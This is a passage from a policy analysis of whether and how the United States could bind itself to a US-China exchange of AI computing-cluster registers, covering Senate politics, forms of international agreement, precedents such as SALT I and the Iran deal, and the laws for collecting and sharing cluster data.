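Neither account mentions a register of clusters, but it is reasonable to infer that a senator who is serious about a verified pause should accept one as part of it, because a pause would be hard to verify without knowing where the large clusters are. However, a senator might also sign a letter like this to put pressure on a president of the other party, then balk at a treaty text that listed sites in their own state.

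The 17 senators who signed the letter made up only a little over a third of the 47 who then caucused with the Democrats, and about a quarter of the votes a treaty needs in a full Senate. Some of the other 30 may agree with the letter without having signed it, but all the signers were Democrats.

Other Democrats attacked Trump the same week for being too soft on China. IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026) reports that Ron Wyden of Oregon accused him of "giving away the store to China" on trade, while Jeff Merkley of Oregon criticized Senate Republicans for blocking a resolution on Beijing's intimidation of critics abroad. Neither was objecting to an AI agreement, but their remarks suggest that Democrats would not automatically support one that Trump made with Xi. On the Republican side, Steve Daines of Montana welcomed constructive talks between the two presidents, then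 said of AI, "It's very important that we continue to lead." He sounded friendlier to diplomacy than Trump often does, but his remarks don't suggest that he would show China a list of American computing clusters.

The two parties have had trouble agreeing even on AI rules for their own country. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, had been working on an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told them, adding that this frustrated him and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

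A stalled domestic bill is only indirect evidence about a treaty's chances. Cruz and Klobuchar both wanted a bill of some kind, and senators might agree more easily on counting chips than on regulating models. But a treaty needs up to 67 votes, while an ordinary bill needs 60 to overcome a filibuster. A treaty also needs China's agreement, which a domestic bill does not.

### Why chip controls are a poor guide

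Senators of both parties do agree on one AI policy, which is to stay ahead of China by restricting its access to advanced chips. On November 6, 2025, Coons and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a resolution to affirm American dominance in AI. *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) lists as cosponsors the Democrats Klobuchar and Shaheen and the Republicans Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. The resolution praises efforts to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and describes China's lack of compute as the main thing holding it back.

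The AI OVERWATCH Act would turn part of that view into law. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in the Senate in spring 2026 with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. It would ban exports of the most capable AI chips to foreign adversaries, according to *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the buyer would not support an adversary's military, intelligence or surveillance work. Trusted American companies would get faster approval for exports to allies.

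Cotton's separate bill on chip tracking is closer to the subject of declarations. It would require advanced chips to have a location-tracking mechanism and exporters to notify the government if a chip was diverted from its approved destination or tampered with. Few ideas in AI policy have as much support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Senate Republicans agreed to put Cotton's version into the annual defense bill.

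A senator can back all of these measures and still oppose a mutual declaration. A declaration would give Beijing information about chips that export controls give only to Washington. It would also constrain later Congresses, at least politically, if made by treaty, whereas Congress can tighten or repeal an export rule at any time. Part of the treaty's value would depend on Chinese officials telling the truth, which export rules don't require, so someone who supports chip controls because they distrust the Chinese government could oppose a register for the same reason.

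A register would not conflict with export controls, since it takes no chips away from the United States and gives none to China. It could even help enforce them, because China would have to either list its smuggled chips or make specific false claims that American intelligence agencies could test. The Office of Senator Chris Coons puts American computing power at 43 to 120 times China's, a range so wide that senators who want to protect the lead have only a rough idea of its size. A Chinese register, checked against satellite images and sales records, would narrow the range.

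Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts holds both positions. She cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in the spring and signed Van Hollen's letter in September. The United States likewise restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union during the Cold War while exchanging data on missiles with it. No Republican has yet both cosponsored the act and signed the letter. Schumer's position is less clear. In the week of the letter, he was pressing Trump to tighten limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and as majority leader he will have to decide how much floor time to give a treaty.

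Obama won votes for New START by promising to spend money on the weapons that the treaty left in place, which suggests how sponsors of a compute treaty might win over the 11 Republicans. A president could offer to sign strict chip controls into law alongside the treaty, giving Banks and Cotton a statute that later presidents could not bargain away in talks with Beijing. Six Republicans have put their names to the Coons-Cotton resolution, the AI OVERWATCH Act or a related bill on chipmaking equipment. Even if the offer won over all six, the sponsors would be five votes short. The offer might also lose China's support for the treaty. Roll Call quotes a Chinese government statement that measures like these "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order".

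## Could a president commit the country without a treaty vote?

A president who could not find those 11 Republicans could still bind the country through an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's two-thirds vote. More than 90% of American international agreements take this form, according to estimates cited in *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide. An executive agreement binds the United States under international law just as a treaty does, so China would have the same legal claim to an American register either way. The choice matters mainly at home, where it affects who can block the agreement and who can end it later.

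### The alternatives to a treaty

A congressional-executive agreement is a binding agreement that ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress authorize or approve. Congress can authorize an agreement in advance, as it did in 2018 when the CLOUD Act let presidents make data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. It can also vote on a finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA).

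The filibuster usually raises that "ordinary majority" to 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans instead of 11. The House would also have to agree.

A sole executive agreement is a binding agreement the president makes on the president's own constitutional authority. Richard Nixon used one in 1973 to end American participation in the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements for settling claims against foreign governments, but it has said little about their limits. Mulligan writes that where the president's authority is unclear, courts are more likely to accept an agreement if Congress has implicitly approved it or stayed silent. A register of Pentagon clusters would probably be closely related to the president's powers as commander in chief. A register of private data centers looks more like a matter of commerce, which the Constitution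 gives to Congress.

The current administration interprets its authority broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers as legal authority for the agreements creating the multilateral Board of Peace and a reconstruction investment fund with Ukraine. If Trump wanted a compute agreement, legal caution probably wouldn't stop him.

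A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not binding in international law. It therefore cannot create a binding duty to declare clusters, though it could serve as a trial run for one. Recent political commitments include a June 2026 memorandum with Iran and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

| Form | Who must approve | Binding abroad? | Force in domestic law | Speed | Exit |
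|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then the president | Yes | Equal to a federal statute if courts can apply it directly; otherwise it needs implementing legislation | Months to decades | The president alone, in practice |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses and the president | Yes | Equal to a federal statute, on the same condition | Usually months; faster if Congress has authorized it in advance | The president alone, unless the statute restricts this |
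| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | Weak: it generally yields to a conflicting statute on matters within Congress's powers | Days, once the text is ready | The president alone |
| Political commitment | The president | No | None | Days, once the text is ready | The president alone, at any time |

If Congress fails to pass the legislation that a binding agreement needs, the United States may breach the agreement, and a president cannot easily fix this alone. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not turn an unimplemented treaty obligation into law binding on state courts. A president acting alone could therefore promise to give Beijing serial numbers that no agency had the power to collect.

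### Who would find out, and when?

The State Department manages new agreements through its Circular 175 procedure, named after a 1955 circular. The department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) requires officials to get written authorization from the secretary of state, or a designee, before they negotiate a significant agreement or hold exploratory talks about one. The request goes to the department's lawyers, who prepare a memorandum on the legal basis, and to any other agency with a substantial interest. Officials also need authorization to sign the final text, and they can request it at the start or later.

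The agencies with an interest in a compute register would surely include Defense and Commerce, so Circular 175 would give Defense a chance to object long before any senator saw a draft. But the circular is an internal procedure, and a determined president could get the signatures quickly.

The procedure also lists eight factors for deciding whether an agreement should be a treaty. Several point toward involving Congress in a compute register. The register would create risks for the nation as a whole, it would probably need legislation, and the United States has usually made arms control agreements as treaties. Urgency and short duration favor a simpler form, but they fit a two-year trial exchange much better than the permanent register in the MIRI draft. The remaining factors are the effect on state laws, Congress's preference, the formality the parties want and international practice. The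 procedure gives no factor a fixed weight, so a competent lawyer could probably defend either answer.

Congress learns about executive agreements through the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which appears in the U.S. Code as *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. At least once a month, the secretary of state must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every international agreement concluded in the previous month, with a description of its legal basis. The State Department must also publish most agreements within 120 days after they take effect. Classified agreements are exempt from publication, and the secretary can send secret parts to Congress in a classified annex.

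The reports give Congress information but no power to veto an agreement. They cover agreements the president has signed but not yet put into effect, which gives opponents time to pass a law against one. But if a compute agreement took effect on signature, Congress might not receive the text until the United States was already bound.

The register might be harder for Congress to obtain. The act defines an agreement's text to include any annex that the parties conclude alongside it, so Congress would presumably receive a first list of clusters attached to the agreement. It might not receive later updates, since they would be data that one government sends another rather than new agreements.

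Since 2023 the act has also covered non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that a committee's chair or senior minority member asks about in writing. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this power to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people deported from the United States, and the administration later submitted it.

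But the act has a large exception for non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. These fall outside the act even if a committee chair requests them in writing. If American and Chinese intelligence officials agreed to swap lists of data centers as a political commitment, the act might not require anyone to tell Congress. The act also requires oral binding agreements to be written down but has no explicit requirement to do the same for oral political commitments, so a spoken understanding between Trump and Xi could leave no text.

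Compliance with the act is also imperfect. In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, made seven recommendations to the State Department, including to report agreements more promptly and completely. The publisher of Lawfare has sued over late and missing publications, and on August 31 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

### Does counting chips limit armaments?

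Opponents of a president acting alone would probably cite the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961. One of its provisions, now 22 U.S.C. § 2573(b), forbids any action under "this chapter or any other Act" that would oblige the country to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner". The president can still take such a step through the treaty power, or if Congress authorizes it in further legislation.

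The statute therefore does not require a two-thirds vote. A congressional-executive agreement would satisfy it, and a political commitment would arguably not trigger it, because political commitments do not legally "obligate" anyone. The main uncertainty is whether the statute would stop a sole executive agreement. No court or agency is known to have applied section 2573(b) to AI, or to a duty that only involves reporting, so the arguments on both sides are inferences from its wording.

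A president's lawyers would first argue that a duty to report chips does not "reduce" or "limit" anything, because a country that reports 40,000 chips still has them and can buy more the next day. Most of the chips would also belong to companies that use them for commercial services, and it is a stretch to call those chips armaments. Before 1994, the provision covered any obligation to limit armaments. Congress then narrowed it to militarily significant obligations, so it would be odd to extend it to a reporting duty.

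The lawyers could also point out that the next section of the code deals separately with "inspections and control systems", which suggests that Congress saw checking weapons as different from limiting them. This only partly helps them, because that section lets the secretary of state plan such systems but put them into effect only "as authorized by law".

A president who relied only on constitutional powers could also argue, more aggressively, that the provision does not apply because the president is not acting under any act of Congress. The current text restricts action under an "Act", whereas the version before 1994 referred to "any other law". This reading would leave the provision with very little effect, and it would be unlikely to persuade the senators the president was trying to bypass.

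Opponents would reply that secrecy is part of military strength. By promising to list every cluster, the United States would give up secret ones, which would limit what its armed forces can do. On this view, a register that included military clusters could matter more militarily than a small cut in weapons.

The argument that a register limits nothing is stronger if the register only requires reporting, especially if it leaves out military sites. But the MIRI draft's rule requiring approval to move chips would restrict the armed forces directly if it covered Pentagon clusters. A president who wanted to avoid section 2573(b) would have to remove that rule.

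Limits on training would change the answer. For any agreement that included them, it would be much safer legally for a president to get approval from Congress or the Senate. A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, with no military exception, would stop the Pentagon from building models it might use to plan operations or attack networks, so it would be hard to deny that the ban was militarily significant. Exempting the military would help legally, but less than it seems, because the ban would still cover private companies that sell models to the armed forces.

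A president could try to split the package, creating a register by sole executive agreement now and seeking limits by treaty later. This would probably be lawful if the first agreement stood alone, but describing the register in the text as preparation for limits would weaken the legal case. Splitting the package would also confirm the suspicion that a register is the first step toward limits.

The Senate takes a stricter view. When it approved several arms control treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American arms only as Article II treaties. The statute still allows approval by legislation, but senators could cite these declarations to oppose a joint resolution on compute.

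If a president ignored these limits, the courts might not intervene. When opponents challenged NAFTA for bypassing the treaty process, a federal appeals court held that whether it had to be a treaty was a political question that judges should not decide. Congress itself would then have to defend section 2573(b), most likely by refusing to provide money or authorize data collection.

### SALT I, Paris and the Iran deal

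In May 1972, Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. Nixon submitted the one on missile defense to the Senate as a treaty. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side for five years while the two governments negotiated a permanent agreement. Nixon sent it to both houses, and Congress approved it by joint resolution in September. This satisfied the 1961 statute, which then covered any limit on armaments, militarily significant or not.

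Nixon avoided a two-thirds vote but still faced a fight over the terms. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, objected that the freeze allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States. Congress added his language urging that no future treaty leave the United States with inferior forces. Senators could do something similar with a compute resolution, for instance by demanding that later agreements preserve the American lead in chips.

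The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977 with no replacement in force. Both governments announced separately that they would keep to it anyway, and the United States largely stayed within the SALT limits until Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The limits influenced American policy for about 14 years, although the first agreement was binding for only five. Support from Congress probably helped at the start, but the agreement also lasted because both sides could verify compliance by satellite and neither was eager to end it.

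Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in September 2016, on the same day as China, without a vote in Congress. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, class it as a sole executive agreement. Mulligan describes its legal basis as mixed, because the Obama administration argued in part that existing statutes gave the president the power to carry it out.

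The Paris Agreement is a closer parallel to a compute register than it might seem, because countries choose their own emissions targets but have a binding duty to report their emissions. But when the United States joined, its agencies already collected that data, and it was already bound to report it under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1992. A president would have no equivalent treaty on compute to build on.

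The Paris Agreement also shows how quickly presidents can reverse each other. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave, but the agreement's own terms, more than anything in American law, delayed the exit until November 2020. Joe Biden rejoined in early 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* records that Trump ordered a second withdrawal in an executive order on January 20, 2025.

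A president can also stop reporting without withdrawing. In April 2025, the administration missed the deadline for the yearly emissions inventory that the 1992 convention requires, although the Senate had approved the treaty and the United States was still a party. This is a worrying precedent for a register with updates due every 90 days.

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 had the weakest legal form of the three. Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief, and Obama treated the text as a political commitment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators signed Tom Cotton's open letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen" and that future Congresses could modify it, which was a roughly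 accurate description of American law.

Congress then gave itself a role through the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed 98 to 1 in May, with only Cotton opposed. The act applied to the deal whether or not it was legally binding, and barred Obama from lifting sanctions Congress had imposed until Congress had time to review the text and vote on it. Because Obama could veto a resolution of disapproval, opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to override him. The deal could therefore survive with the support of only 34 senators, the same number needed to block a treaty. In the end, 42 senators prevented a final vote on the resolution.

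Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, less than three years after Obama had agreed to it. Some observers had argued that a UN Security Council resolution made parts of it binding, but that did not stop him. Part of the lesson for an agreement on computing clusters is timing. Obama completed the Iran deal in his second term, when his party was in the minority in both houses of Congress, so continued US participation depended almost entirely on who won the next election.

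Congress could pass a similar review act for AI agreements. Congress's leverage would be somewhat different, since a register involves no sanctions for the president to lift, but it could refuse to fund the filings or to require companies to supply the data.

### Would a treaty last longer?

A treaty would be harder to make than an executive agreement, but a later president could end it about as easily. On January 7, 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave the 1992 climate convention, along with more than 60 other agreements and organizations. Nevitt and Patel think his exit from the convention will likely stand, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own for decades and courts have repeatedly declined to stop them. When members of Congress challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defense treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979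 without deciding whether he had that power.

Some scholars reject this practice. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, proposes that a president should need the same kind of approval to leave an agreement as to enter it. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, extends the case for congressional participation to the Paris agreement and even the Iran deal. No court has adopted the idea, and an administration that wanted to stop sharing data with China would have little reason to follow it voluntarily.

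The executive branch's own legal opinions suggest that a congressional-executive agreement could be harder to leave than a treaty. In 2018, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Trump could withdraw from NAFTA, a congressional-executive agreement, without Congress's approval because presidents have that power unless the authorizing statute restricts it. In 2020, the same office concluded that a law requiring 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty was unconstitutional because Congress cannot restrict the president's power to leave treaties.

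If both opinions stand, supporters of a register might do better to put an exit rule in a statute than to seek a treaty. The 1948 law on joining the World Health Organization, which provides for a year's notice before leaving, offers some precedent. Trump's first administration followed that timetable in 2020, and Biden cancelled the withdrawal before the year was up.

A treaty may, however, be easier to rejoin. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's original consent survives a withdrawal, so a later president could rejoin without another vote. The United States might then leave a compute treaty under one administration and return under the next, though China would not have to keep sending its own lists while the United States was out.

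### One agreement, four routes

Suppose that in March 2027 Trump and Xi agree to exchange confidential lists of every cluster above 100,000 H100-equivalents, with updates every 90 days. The agreement does not limit training or provide for inspectors, and either side can leave on six months' notice.

The Senate could approve an agreement to declare AI computing clusters as a treaty if Trump supported it, but the first lists of clusters might not arrive for a year or more. Senate consent would give the agreement more prestige and might make it easier for the United States to rejoin after a withdrawal, but Congress would probably still have to pass a law on collecting the data.

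The agreement could pass both houses in a single bill as a congressional-executive agreement. The same bill could require companies to report their clusters, punish officials who leaked the lists, and require notice to Congress before any exit. It would also satisfy section 2573(b). The main risk is that some Republicans who liked the agreement might insist on a treaty to protect the Senate's role. Even so, this looks like the best route for a binding register, because Congress would probably have to legislate anyway.

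A declaration agreement made as a sole executive agreement could take effect on the day of signature. The government knows about its own clusters, and so few private sites exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents that officials might be able to identify the rest by asking their owners. This would not work with the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 chips. Even with the higher threshold, one owner's refusal could leave the American list incomplete and put the United States in breach.

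The two governments could exchange the same lists just as quickly under a political commitment. A company's refusal would be embarrassing but would not put the country in breach, and either government could stop at any time. Trump seems most likely to accept this version, given his preference for voluntary commitments. The declaration would not be binding, but a few successful exchanges might persuade Congress to approve one that is.

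China would know from the US withdrawals from the Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal that none of the four forms reliably binds the president who takes office in January 2029. This would matter less for a register than it did for the Iran deal, in which Iran had to dismantle equipment in return for benefits that were supposed to continue for years. The two countries would exchange lists at the same time, and each would keep what it had received if the other quit. American opponents could object that leaving the agreement would stop further updates but China would still have the locations it had already received.

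## Which laws would let Washington collect the data it would declare?

Whichever legal form a president chose, the government would need a list of American clusters to declare, and private companies own most of the large ones. No federal rule in force requires the owners to report where their chips are or how many they have. Officials could learn a fair amount from satellite images and building permits, but a wrong guess in a binding declaration could put the United States in breach. The government's one attempt to require cluster reports lasted less than 15 months.

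### The 2023 order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of very large AI models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". Owners had to disclose each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*.

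The order did not require reporting of chip types, serial numbers or interconnect details, all of which the MIRI draft would put on its register. Beijing could therefore have used an American list compiled under the order to learn how powerful a site was, but not to trace individual chips.

Until Commerce set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. At the 16-bit speed that Scher and colleagues use for an H100, the threshold works out as:

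10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

But the order did not specify how precise the operations had to be, and the answer depends heavily on that. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero.

| How one counts an H100's speed | Operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
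|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 trillion | About 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | About 51,000 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 trillion | About 25,000 |

The hypothetical Nebraska site with 40,000 H100s would be exempt under the first two methods and covered under the third. Any agreement with this kind of threshold would have to specify the method. Otherwise, the two governments could both report honestly and still produce lists that couldn't be compared.

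The threshold, measured in 16-bit operations, was about 6,300 times the MIRI draft's 16 chips and almost the same as MIRI's alternative of 100,000. Because it applied to each data center separately, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighboring buildings could have argued that it had nothing to report.

### A rule that Commerce never finished

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed making the duty permanent. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on clusters and on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The capacity threshold stayed at 10^20 operations per second, but the networking threshold rose to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for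 the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) excluded sparse operations from the count, which removed one source of confusion, and estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds.

The proposal's quarterly reports would have matched the MIRI draft's 90-day updates almost exactly. It also required some companies to affirm each quarter that they had nothing to report, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). This would help an international register, because a company hiding a cluster would have to make a false statement rather than just stay quiet.

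The proposal was a worse fit in one respect, because it applied to "covered U.S. persons", including the foreign branches of American companies, whereas a compute declaration covers a territory. Commerce would have had to remove American-owned clusters located abroad from the list before sending it to anyone.

Commerce took public comments, including from industry, but never issued a final rule. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

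### The Defense Production Act

Revoking the order did not remove the legal power behind it. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) explains that the order directed Commerce to use its authority under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defense. Presidents mostly use the act to give government orders priority or to subsidize factories. Section 705 also lets the government demand reports from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the military. A president could revive the duty to report clusters by telling Commerce to use section 705 again.

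A company might challenge this in court by arguing that a permanent duty to report every quarter is not an industry study. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Commerce could reply that the armed forces rely on AI companies, so the government has good reason to know how much computing capacity they have. This argument seems decent if the data stays in Washington, but it is weaker if the purpose is to inform China, because that has little to do with studying American industry.

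Section 705 is also weakly enforced. The maximum fine for willfully refusing to report is $10,000, although a court can add up to a year in prison. By comparison, a cluster at the order's threshold would contain about $3 billion worth of H100s at 2025 prices.

A more basic problem is that the act keeps expiring. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals by Congress. Congress also let the act lapse in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the act's latest expiration date as September 30, 2026. Section 705 expires with the act, though a few other provisions are permanent.

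It is unclear whether Congress has extended the act past that date. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described money still going to a gas pipeline in late October. That is only weak evidence that section 705 is in force, because the act lets some earlier commitments continue after it expires. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts during the 2025 lapse but could carry out existing ones.

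Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, proposed an extension to 2031 in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Congress could also include an extension in the next government funding bill, since the current stopgap runs out on December 11 (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). A president who planned to rely on section 705 would first have to settle whether it was still in force, because a company that did not want to report would certainly check.

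### Bills about developers, not owners

Congress could instead write a reporting duty into one of the AI bills it is now considering. Four proposals from 2026 would give federal officials new information about the most advanced AI. But they mainly regulate companies that develop models, and a register would require information from companies that own chips. A cloud provider with 500,000 chips and no advanced model of its own could fall outside all four.

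The FRONTIER Act began as a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives) defines a "frontier developer" by the computing power it uses to train a model. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July bill's main duties are safety frameworks, transparency reports on new models and incident reports. None of these is a list of clusters, although an incident report might mention where a model was running.

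Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor. They describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could reasonably ask an applicant which cluster trained the model. Over time, the answers might reveal many of the largest training sites. They would not reveal clusters that only run finished models or that train models the developer never releases, and those omissions would matter a lot to a rival government.

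The SAFE AI Act would probably come closest to collecting cluster data. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline in November and a draft text on December 2. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest of these inputs to count, and the center could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing how much each developer had. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, the first useful data might not arrive until late 2028.

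The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress looks less promising. It sets a compute threshold of 10^25 and a revenue test of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). A training threshold identifies the developer of a large model but doesn't show how many chips the developer owns. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^25 in a little over a day, and a much smaller cluster could do so in a few weeks. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

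State laws do not supply the missing cluster data. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to list their clusters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the safety framework requirements in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor closely matched those in the state laws, which may explain why the federal bill does not require a list of clusters either.

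None of the four federal proposals is known to let a regulator pass cluster data to a foreign government or international body. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor would have let state attorneys general opt to receive all the non-public information from its reporting and auditing system, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. It also would have directed federal agencies to form coalitions with allied governments on research and technical standards, according to commentary by LawAI, a legal research group. A coalition on standards would not need a list of American data centers and would not include China.

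The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* defined a "covered data center" using the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^20 operations per second. The bill expired when that Congress ended, but a sponsor could copy its definition into the SAFE AI Act and apply a reporting duty to owners.

### Could officials legally hand the list over?

Officials would also need legal authority to send the data abroad. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authorization. Violators face up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. A cluster's chip count would probably qualify as confidential, so a bill that does not mention foreign sharing would probably not allow it.

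A statute approving the exchange would solve this problem, and a treaty might if courts could apply it directly. A sole executive agreement would be a much weaker basis for disclosure, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that even an agency's own regulation authorizes disclosure only if it rests on power that Congress granted. A president could argue that an agreement with Beijing counts as law, but the officials who sent the list would risk prosecution.

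Under the Defense Production Act, if a company asks the government to keep its section 705 data confidential, officials may not disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". That determination would be awkward for Trump, given his objection to opening up, but another president could argue that getting China's list in return served national defense better than secrecy. Congress probably did not have such an exchange in mind, but the wording leaves the decision to the president.

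Companies could also demand compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may have to pay if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. Warning owners in advance that their data may be disclosed would weaken their claims, but perhaps not defeat them. Pesticide makers in that case had chosen to submit data in return for permission to sell their products, whereas a cluster owner would get nothing for its report.

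Public records law is less of an obstacle. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts confidential business information and properly classified documents. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the business exemption covers information that a company keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. A cluster report would usually qualify. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would add an exemption for assessment reports, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Such exemptions could prevent journalists and competitors from obtaining an American register, but they would not authorize anyone to give it to China.

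Whether export controls apply to the register depends on how much detail it contains. They cover technical information needed to develop, make or use controlled products. An address and a chip count probably do not qualify, but detailed network designs might. A visit by foreign inspectors is more likely to trigger them, because American rules can treat showing a foreigner controlled equipment as an export if the person learns controlled technology by looking at it. The Commerce Department could deal with this by issuing a license or writing an exception, like those its rules already include for international nuclear and chemical weapons inspections.

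### When inspectors come to the door

The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, would restrict inspections more than reports. The Supreme Court explained in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that the government can generally require a company's business records if the company can object before a neutral decision-maker. A requirement to file quarterly cluster reports would probably pass this test if companies could appeal it.

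Inspectors may need a warrant to enter a private data center. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need one if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get an "administrative" warrant without suspecting a crime if they show that they chose the site under a neutral plan, such as a random draw from the register. This would work well for routine visits to declared sites. Warrants for challenge inspections would be harder to get, because a rival government might name a site without revealing why, and an American judge would still want a reason.

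Courts let inspectors enter without a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as mining and gun sales. Data centers are not among them, and one new reporting law probably would not change that. An agreement with China could not waive the warrant requirement either, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. Congress would have to create a warrant procedure, as it did when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention.

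### What a president could do alone

A president could do quite a lot without waiting for Congress, particularly if the register covered only the largest sites.

| Gap | President alone | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| No duty on owners to report | Restore the 2023 order, if section 705 is in force | Create a permanent duty with much larger penalties |
| No clear authority to send the list abroad | Make a national-defense finding, or get the owners' consent | Name the recipient and authorize the transfer |
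| Export controls | Issue a license or an exception | Not needed |
| No right to enter private sites | Inspect where the owner agrees | Create a warrant procedure |

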